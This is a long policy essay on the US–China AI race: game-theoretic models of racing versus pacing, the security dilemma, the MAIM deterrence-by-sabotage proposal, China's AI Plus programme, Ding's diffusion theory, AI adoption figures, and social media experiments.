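In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once, but real competitors watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their development speed, between 0 and 1, at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is less than 1. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. *Pacing* means limiting development so that safety research can keep up.

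A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research, the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, only pacing is stable. Between these two cut-offs, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller hazard would be enough to make pacing stable.

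Between the cut-offs, both firms would do better if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profits if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down. Slowing down lowers its profit by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

Below the lower cut-off, the firms prefer racing even after allowing for disasters. Racing may still be bad for the public, because the firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments would presumably count more of the harm than firms do, which would make pacing easier, but they would also count military advantages that a profit formula leaves out.

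Secret models make pacing harder. If a company uses a model internally for months before release, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. At middling levels of risk, pacing continues only if the delay is short. This is a disadvantage of withholding models from release, even for a country that does so out of caution. An early release would reveal a company's progress but also help rivals copy the model. Telling rivals or inspectors what the company has built would reveal its progress with less copying.

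*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop racing but never restart. When news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops. Faster news mostly helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

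These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information because the effect of information depends on what rivals learn and whether they can act on it. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason to slow down if it knows the rival has slowed down. A public ranking of models shows a lot about rivals' capability but very little about whether they are holding back.

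### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

People who argue about the AI race often have one of three simple games in mind. In each, each country chooses to hold back or race. The tables below use Armstrong and colleagues' values for success, disaster and a rival's success, multiplied by 100. If both countries hold back, each is equally likely to build a safe AI first. If one races alone, it wins but has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The first number in each pair is America's payoff and the second is China's.

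In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. This happens if enmity is 0.8 and the risk is still 15% when both race:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 17, 85 |
| **US races** | 85, 17 | 51, 51 |

In *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head for a crash and the first to swerve loses, each side wants to race only if the other holds back. Here enmity is 0.4, and two countries racing together have a 60% chance of disaster because each pushes the other to cut corners:

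| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 80, 80 | 51, 85 |
| **US races** | 85, 51 | 32, 32 |

In a *stag hunt*, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. This happens if enmity is 0.2 and the risk is 15% whether one country races or both do:

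| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 90, 90 | 68, 85 |
| **US races** | 85, 68 | 77, 77 |

Which game America is in depends on how it would respond to China. In a stag hunt, America would hold back if it knew that China was holding back, and race if it knew that China was racing. In a game of chicken, it would do the opposite of what China did. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race in either case, even though it would prefer both countries holding back to both racing.

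The answers depend on facts about AI as well as on attitudes. With these payoffs, racing alone is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is less than half the enmity. If America thought a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster, holding back would make sense only if the risk exceeded 50%. At an enmity of 0.2, a risk above 10% would be enough. Evidence that a lead in AI brings only modest power would lower the enmity, because losing would then do less harm. Evidence that companies cannot control their most advanced models would raise the estimated risk. The game is Chicken only if two hurried projects are also much more dangerous than one.

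*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model with similar elements. Governments either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the advantage of winning ranges from none to total. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This is plausible if coming second is tolerable, but less so if it means subordination to the winner.

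In the Fortune essay *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) also favour the stag hunt. They argue that both countries can have AI models, since one person's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it, and that both would gain from trade and from preventing accidents. This argument holds for medical research and office software but is weaker for military power, where one side's gain can be the other's loss however many copies of a model exist.

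Statements by company leaders also suggest a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed, though he doubted that anyone could enforce one. But a leader who expects no rival to pause risks nothing by saying this. Better evidence would come from how companies and governments respond when a rival visibly slows down.

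*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest case that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the country it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will do the same. The paper concludes that even imperfect ways for the two countries to check on each other's behaviour could prevent a race.

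The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the stag hunt table above, America would need to be about 63% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself, because a country loses little by racing alone and a lot by being left behind. If superintelligence would put the loser at the winner's mercy, each country would want to be surer still. A more dangerous race gives both countries more reason to hold back together, but each will find it harder to trust the other if being left behind is also dangerous.

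### The security dilemma

A stag hunt can turn into a race even if neither country wants one. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis explained this with the security dilemma, in which neither state can prove that its precautions are only defensive. The problem is worst when offensive weapons look like defensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending.

AI has the first of these features, since the same chips can run a chatbot, find flaws in a rival's networks or help repair one's own, and a data centre gives little sign of which it is doing. What people say about their plans adds to the fear. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Supporters see this as a plan for protecting democracy, but Chinese leaders could easily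 interpret it as a plan for ending Communist rule in China.

Each side may also mistake the other's ordinary progress for an attempt to dominate. The American reaction to Khrushchev's boasts shows how damaging such a mistake can be. China might respond to American talk of winning by starting the project Americans fear, and Americans would then believe they had been right.

### Why a race for a decisive prize may defeat itself

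Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions behind the most urgent case for racing also make racing extremely dangerous. The assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

China might attack the project's data centres or chip factories, a danger AI Frontiers also raised. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have to attack before the project was complete. It might judge that a limited attack would not lead to an all-out nuclear war. Mateusz adds that even a country that expects to win has some reason to strike first, since a strike could remove its remaining chance of losing.

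Chinese spying does little to solve this problem, because America loses its lead if China can steal the project's research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways America could avoid the problem: China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, America hides its progress, or China believes it can win. They reject all three, arguing that America has no reason to race against a country that isn't racing, that it can't hide such large data centres, and that a race close enough to reassure China would leave no time for safety.

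The first reply is the weakest, because even if China is not yet racing, America might want a head start in case it begins. The best answer to this objection is that an American crash programme would probably prompt China to start racing.

Even without a war, the winner would have to control its AI. A sudden leap in ability is the most likely route to a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It is also the hardest kind of progress to control, since methods that work on one model may fail on a much stronger one only weeks later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing hurts safety even without a sudden leap, because companies that hurry spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers learn less about making those models safe before the next level arrives.

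Even if the winner controlled its AI, American democracy would be at risk, because the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China.

The argument is strong against a government project to build superintelligence and gain permanent dominance. It gives little reason to oppose wanting better models, more customers or a more productive economy, and Katzke and Futerman agree that America can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. Anyone who doubts that a decisive advantage is possible can reject their starting point, but governments that believe it is possible will still act on that belief. Mateusz suggests that two countries racing for an advantage neither can gain could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, in which both have new weapons but neither is dominant.

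### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to maintain stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time, and Schmidt had earlier chaired the commission that urged Washington to compete harder with China. They argue that no great power will let another build an AI that could dominate it, and that each can prevent this by sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

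Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to secret interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Defence would be difficult. Spies and hackers could get into even an underground data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that one could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

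Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, though states would have to work to keep it stable. They suggest that governments agree on which actions are more serious than others, put large data centres far from cities, and give each other enough information to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They also advise against fortifying data centres, because a country that thought itself safe from sabotage might be more willing to try for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason.

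The plan depends on seeing what a rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a balance is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can do enough damage. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether a rival is using the chips inside to answer customers' questions or to train a much stronger model. Even a site's size is hard to judge from outside, as Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre showed. Spies could learn more, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But if AI made research ten times faster, a rival that noticed a month late would have missed ten months of progress at the old rate.

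Secret sabotage is also hard to reconcile with deterrence, because a threat can deter only if the target knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But if an American company blames a sabotaged run on a software bug, the failure won't make it fear China. Openly damaging an American data centre would make the threat clear, but it would also invite retaliation.

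The risk of escalation is the more serious objection. If companies protect themselves against hackers, as they should for many other reasons, the milder forms of sabotage stop working and only the violent ones are left. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Leaders might therefore doubt that their rival would do it, in which case the threat wouldn't deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but that is true only while hacking works.

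MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with submarines that can survive an attack can wait, because it can retaliate afterwards. But an attack on a rival's AI project is useful only before the project succeeds, so in a crisis both sides would be under pressure to act early on incomplete information. A false alarm, such as a large new data centre built for ordinary customers, could lead to an attack on a country that had not tried for dominance.

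States have sabotaged weapons programmes they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. Of these targets, only North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and it was far weaker than the United States, so the cases provide little evidence of what would follow an attack on the United States or China.

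The threat of sabotage is therefore a good reason to avoid an open bid for dominance, but it is less dependable as a way to keep the peace. It applies mainly to projects that a rival would see as a path to superintelligence. A country that used most of its chips to run existing models in factories, hospitals and offices would give its rivals much less reason to attack, and might still gain a great deal of economic power.

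## China's AI Plus programme and the race to put AI to use

China's government has chosen something close to this course. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published AI Plus, a ten-year programme to bring AI into nearly every industry and public service. Some critics of the American AI race see it as a sign that China is competing to get AI widely used while the US government worries about who builds the best model. If they are right, the United States could stay months ahead in developing AI and still lose what Dan Wang calls "the AI future".

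### What the programme asks for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumer goods and services, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. Its proposals include crop breeding, factory software, virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, and emotional companionship.

The only numerical targets are for smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their "penetration rate" should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully become an "intelligent economy" and society. The State Council doesn't explain what the 70% is a percentage of. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI in them, so China could make a lot of progress towards the target just through people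 replacing their old phones.

The programme sets no penalties for companies or provinces that fall short. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, coordinates it, and each ministry and region adapts it to local conditions. The government relies mostly on public money, state purchasing, shared computing power and examples for others to copy. It also sets up pilot bases, where companies test AI on problems common to a whole industry, and calls for rules that leave room for failed trials.

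Ministries and cities have since issued more specific plans. One for manufacturing, published in translation by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 exemplary companies, three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, and specialised models for every industrial sector. In July 2026 Beijing's city government issued measures on AI agents that require every district to pick a priority (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing*, 2026).

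Planners worry about too much enthusiasm as well as too little. Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action* reported that when the programme began, an NDRC official promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and copying for its own sake. The worry is reasonable because local officials want to please the central government, which has asked for high adoption figures.

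### Results by late 2026

At a news conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC said that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). The NDRC put the penetration rate of AI in China's key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) found a much lower figure, with just over 30% of manufacturers above a minimum size having adopted AI. Both figures could be correct. If eight industries out of ten had some companies using AI, an official could call that 80% penetration, even if most companies in all ten used none. Xinhua doesn't define the rate or list the key industries, so the 30% figure is the better guide to how many factories use AI.

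China has more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, where AI commonly inspects products, monitors production and diagnoses faults, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). It also has more than 30 national pilot bases, though some are unfinished. In the eastern city of Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, where it plans 20 demonstration projects. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports that China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026.

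Most of these figures count what China has built or installed. They don't show how much more a smart factory produces than an ordinary one, or whether its owner would have bought the same equipment without AI Plus. The programme was only 15 months old at the end of November 2026, and manufacturers had been automating for years before it began.

Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the limits of large AI models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories need very reliable systems and good data, every production line is different, and each project has to justify its cost. A chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred tries may still be useful in an office, but a controller that makes a wrong movement that often could wreck a production line. Getting a newer model a few months earlier would not remove most of these obstacles.

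### Useful AI or superintelligence

The text of AI Plus fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers want useful AI rather than AGI. The programme promotes AI that can improve harvests or run warehouses, and it measures success by how widely people use AI.

But Chan also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. Some of this ambition has official backing. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) reports on a programme hosted by Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national body that advises the government. AI Plus itself supports new model designs and very large computing clusters, which a country would need to build stronger models as well as to run existing ones. China has since started using its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely at home.

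Chinese companies may want AGI, but their spending, which is better evidence than slogans, does not yet match the American attempt to build it. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

China's interest in useful AI may stem partly from having too few chips. Chan lists the shortage of computing power and capital among its causes, alongside Beijing's own priorities. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the effect of export controls in the plan's efforts to get more out of existing hardware, partly by moving businesses onto cloud computing. If chips became plentiful, Beijing might put more of them into a race for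 AGI.

For now, AI Plus undermines one American argument for haste, which is that China is already racing to build superintelligence and the US can stop it only by racing just as fast.

### Ding's theory of how technology makes great powers

Whether China's emphasis on putting AI to use is a better way to win depends on how new technologies change the balance of power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers the best-known theory of this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Five scholars reviewed the book, and Ding replied, in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

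Ding starts from the idea of a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, which has uses in most industries, keeps improving for a long time and makes other inventions more valuable. Because so many industries can use it, its largest benefits come from ordinary businesses outside the industry that invented it. For example, if a leading industry that makes up 5% of an economy doubles its output, the economy grows by 5%. If industries that make up 80% of the economy each raise their output by only 10%, it grows by 8%.

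These benefits arrive slowly, since businesses have to learn how to use the technology and often reorganise their work. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in the 1990s. During this delay, other countries can copy the invention. The country that spreads the invention most widely through its economy then has faster productivity growth, and can overtake a richer rival if the difference lasts for decades.

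In Ding's account, a technology spreads fastest where many people have the right engineering skills. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent it, but thousands of companies need employees who can adapt it to their own machines and customers. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that train such people "skill infrastructure".

Ding opposes the older theory that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and keeping the profits. Under that theory, a government should hurry to the frontier and stop its secrets leaking. Ding's theory implies that it should instead speed up adoption by training people and helping businesses use existing technology.

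### The historical evidence

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain did well because it trained many mechanics and engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working people. This helped machinery spread through many British industries.

In the late nineteenth century the United States raised its productivity faster than Germany, even though Germany led the world in chemistry and, according to the older theory, should have gained the most. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and used basic chemical processes across many industries, though German scientists had made more of the famous discoveries.

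Japan is the most useful precedent for this debate, because Americans in the 1980s feared Japan much as they now fear China. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and several other new industries. But computers spread further and faster through the American economy, which pulled ahead in the 1990s.

The roundtable's reviewers mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to inventions, but they doubt parts of Ding's explanation. David Kang, a specialist in East Asia, thinks Japan failed to catch up with America mainly because it had far fewer people and put off economic reforms. China has four times America's population, so it could match the size of America's economy with a quarter of the income per person. Ding answers that size alone doesn't make a country powerful. By that standard Japan was a serious challenger, since in the early 1990s its economy reached 71%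 of the size of America's and its income per person about 85%. China's economy was around 65% of the size of America's in 2025, and it trailed America in efficiency by more than Japan had.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea from patents by measuring how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. The uncertainty is a smaller problem for AI than for most new technologies, because people already use AI in fields as different as medicine and programming.

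Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. An AI agent might, for example, write the software that connects it to a company's records, which is part of the work that requires a trained engineer in Ding's theory. The faster AI improves at such work, the less a country's existing skills may matter and the more valuable a lead in models may become. For now, Yang's list of obstacles suggests that factories still need many people who understand both AI and the production line.

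### China's diffusion deficit

By Ding's measures China has been better at inventing than at spreading what it invents. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a congressional commission, divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included the strength of links between universities and businesses. Ding then averaged each country's world rankings in each group:

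| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China was almost level with the United States in innovation but 20 places behind in diffusion. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares it with the Soviet deficit that led Western observers to overestimate the country's technology after the Second World War. Chinese consumers had taken up mobile payments very quickly, but businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and smart sensors.

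The gap was also wide in AI skills. Ding counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–21. Between 2015 and 2019, the United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by people in universities and companies as China did. Ding (2024) argues more generally in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that such evidence should count for more in judging whether China is about to overtake America.

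These rankings show the order of countries but not the distance between them, and they depend on Ding's judgement about which indicators belonged in which group. Kang also points to Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to using labour and capital more productively. A country that was bad at absorbing technology would have struggled to grow that way.

A bigger problem is that the data predate both ChatGPT and AI Plus, and China has since improved in at least one area where Ding found it weak. China now uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. China has also expanded AI teaching since 2018, when it created an AI degree, and AI Plus calls for AI lessons at every level of education.

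In October 2025 Ding still judged the United States "well positioned to win" the contest to spread AI, but criticised its leaders for focusing on keeping inventions from China. Ding recommends paying for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses use AI, and keeping universities open to Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers. These measures don't require companies to release models sooner.

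### How many people and businesses use AI

The best regular figures for China come from the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body that estimates how many people use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other material. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), the news site Huanqiu and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) report its successive estimates:

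| Date | Users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The number grew fastest in the first half of 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1 and before AI Plus existed, so the programme can't have caused that growth. A popular free model may have attracted more users than any government plan.

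These estimates count anyone who uses AI, whether to find a recipe or to design a machine. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76% of users in the 2026 survey asked AI questions, 48% used it for images or video and 38% for working with text. Office use is growing, though, with people using AI office applications more than twice as often as a year earlier.

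Klaassen and McDonald say that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have made AI part of their work. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's figure is lower, at just over 30%, but it covers only manufacturers above a certain size. Offices can often start using AI with a subscription, while factories may need new sensors and machines, so manufacturers are likely to be slower in any country. The two figures don't show that America is ahead, but they give little support to Klaassen and McDonald's suggestion that China may be years ahead.

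Their stronger evidence concerns physical industry. China has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. But much of the equipment in ports and car factories depends on older kinds of automation, so it is weak evidence of how well a country will use today's general-purpose models. They also cite Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital, a simulation in which AI programs played both the doctors and the patients. Describing it as a place where virtual doctors treated thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy makes it sound like stronger evidence than it is.

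China is probably ahead in putting AI into factories and machines, and the United States may well be ahead in offices and software. A single ranking would hide that difference and would depend on the definition of adoption, a problem the historian Victor Seow raises in the roundtable on Ding's book. He warns that large technical systems often look more coherent from a distance than they are, and that people tend to overstate them. The gap between the adoption figures of 80% of key industries and 30% of manufacturers is a good example.

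### Whether distrust holds America back

Klaassen and McDonald think the main limit on American adoption is public trust. They cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. In their view, people who think they will lose their jobs or their privacy to AI will resist using it and may oppose it politically. They conclude that independent testing, worker protections and a public say in how AI is used would speed up adoption.

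Polls from 2026 show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. One example it gives is a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

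But these polls measure feelings, and a person can think AI is developing too fast while using it every day at work. Chinese people are more than twice as likely as Americans to say they trust AI. If trust were the main limit on using it, Chinese companies should be far ahead of American ones, but the business figures show no such gap. The problems Yang lists as holding back Chinese manufacturers are also practical ones that American manufacturers would share.

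Trust may be as much a result of adoption as a cause of it. Klaassen and McDonald suggest that Chinese people expect to benefit from new technology because payments, transport and public services improved so much over the past two decades. If so, Americans might come to trust AI after it had helped them, and a campaign to reassure them beforehand would achieve little. A release that harmed many users would reduce trust.

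Distrust probably matters most where people can refuse AI or vote against it. Warehouse workers seldom choose their software, but patients can object to an AI diagnosis and parents to an AI tutor. Chinese experts are cautious about the same areas. Zhu Keli, an economist who spoke to Xinhua, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, and advises against rushing in education, health care and government. Voters can also slow AI by electing politicians who restrict it, and majorities in both American parties already think it is moving too fast.

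Klaassen and McDonald's advice is therefore more convincing for hospitals and schools than for the economy as a whole. They don't show that any particular safeguard has increased adoption, though the White House shares their view that distrust delays it. They are right to warn against copying Beijing, which can deploy AI quickly partly because Chinese citizens have weaker privacy rights and fewer ways to object.

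### More use without as much more output

AI can be widely adopted and still produce small results. The clearest evidence comes from programmers, who took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

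Writing code is only part of making software. People also have to decide what to build, test it, check that it is safe and persuade someone to use it. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed for a new product. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the total time falls by 15%, and a team can finish about 18% more products in a year. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only about 43% more unless the other work also got faster.

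The extra coding may have had benefits that the study's measures miss, such as fewer faults in existing programs. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, counting how many people use AI, or how often, will overstate what an economy gains from it. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report that found no measurable effect on profit or loss in 95% of American AI deployments. That figure dates from before 2026, and models have improved since. Companies may also need more than a few months to see a result.

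China's targets encourage the same mistake, because an official can raise the penetration rate of AI agents by installing them in offices that have little use for them. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to Chinese growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. Building data centres raises output whether or not anyone uses them well. Zhu wants companies to choose projects with measurable returns and warns against favouring concepts over practical results.

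American companies have the better models but face the same problem. A business that needs three years to retrain staff and reorganise work gains little from getting a new model three months early.

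## Social media as a test of whether being first helps

Few people used AI chatbots before 2023, so nobody can yet say whether spreading them quickly makes a country stronger. Social media has a longer history. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, draws a warning from it in GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, a 2025 interview with Ian Bremmer. He says that America beat China to social media and that this "made us radically weaker". He thinks the real contest is over who is better at applying a technology and governing its use.

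### Harris's argument

Harris supports using AI in factories, medicine and science, and wants America's armed forces to keep up with China's. He objects to releasing chatbots to the whole public, including children, before anyone knows how they affect people's minds. He blames these releases on the way companies compete. A company that releases an impressive model attracts users, which helps it raise money, buy chips, hire researchers and train a stronger model. It therefore wants people to use its chatbot as much as possible, even if it sells no advertising. Social media companies had a similar motive because they sold their users' attention to advertisers. On the podcast The Great Simplification, Harris calls social media a "baby AI" that only chose which posts people saw, yet still damaged democracies and made a generation anxious.

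His argument has four premises:

1. America was ahead of China in social media.
2. Social media made America weaker than it would otherwise have been.
3. Much of the damage came from how companies designed and spread their products, so better rules could have prevented it.
4. AI companies have similar incentives, and chatbots can do similar damage.

If all four are true, being first in AI will not strengthen America unless it also governs AI better than it governed social media.

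Facebook opened in 2004, and American platforms spread across most of the world before any Chinese rival did. But that lead didn't last, even in America. American teenagers now spend about an hour and a half a day on TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created, and an hour on Instagram, according to *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026). In 2024 Congress was worried enough about Chinese influence to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban.

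Whether social media made America weaker depends on what counts as weakness. Worse mental health would count, since it affects how well people learn and work. So would citizens who know less, distrust elections or hate the other party. Revenue, skilled engineers and influence abroad would count as strengths. A race is about relative strength, so if social media did equal damage in America and China, it didn't change which of them was stronger.

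### Paying people to leave Facebook

Heavy users of social media are often less happy than other people, but unhappiness may also lead people to use social media more. Researchers can test whether a platform makes people less happy by paying randomly chosen users to leave it and comparing them with users who stay.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, 2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 presidential election. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Afterwards, they asked all the users how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one score. Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved the score by 0.060 standard deviations,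 enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, though that result could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

These effects are small. For comparison, a typical psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and young Americans' emotional state, measured differently, worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The experiment may understate the benefit of spending less time online, because people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them.

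Other experiments measured people's political knowledge and their feelings about their opponents. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that recruited 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election, and compares the results with those of earlier studies. The political results from 2020 come from *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues).

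| Experiment | Time off Facebook | Well-being | Polarisation | Political knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | One month | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | About a week | Higher | Higher, between ethnic groups | Lower |
| United States, 2020 | Six weeks | Higher | No effect | No clear effect |
| France, 2022 | About three weeks | Higher | No effect | Lower |

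Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the studies available in 2024 and estimated that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers political knowledge by 0.09. The average effect on polarisation was zero. People who left in 2020 knew less about general news but may have believed fewer false stories. They were just as likely to vote and to accept the election as legitimate.

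Changing what people see has had equally little effect on their politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment on 23,377 American users in 2020. The researchers showed these users about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their opinions and hostility to opponents did not measurably change.

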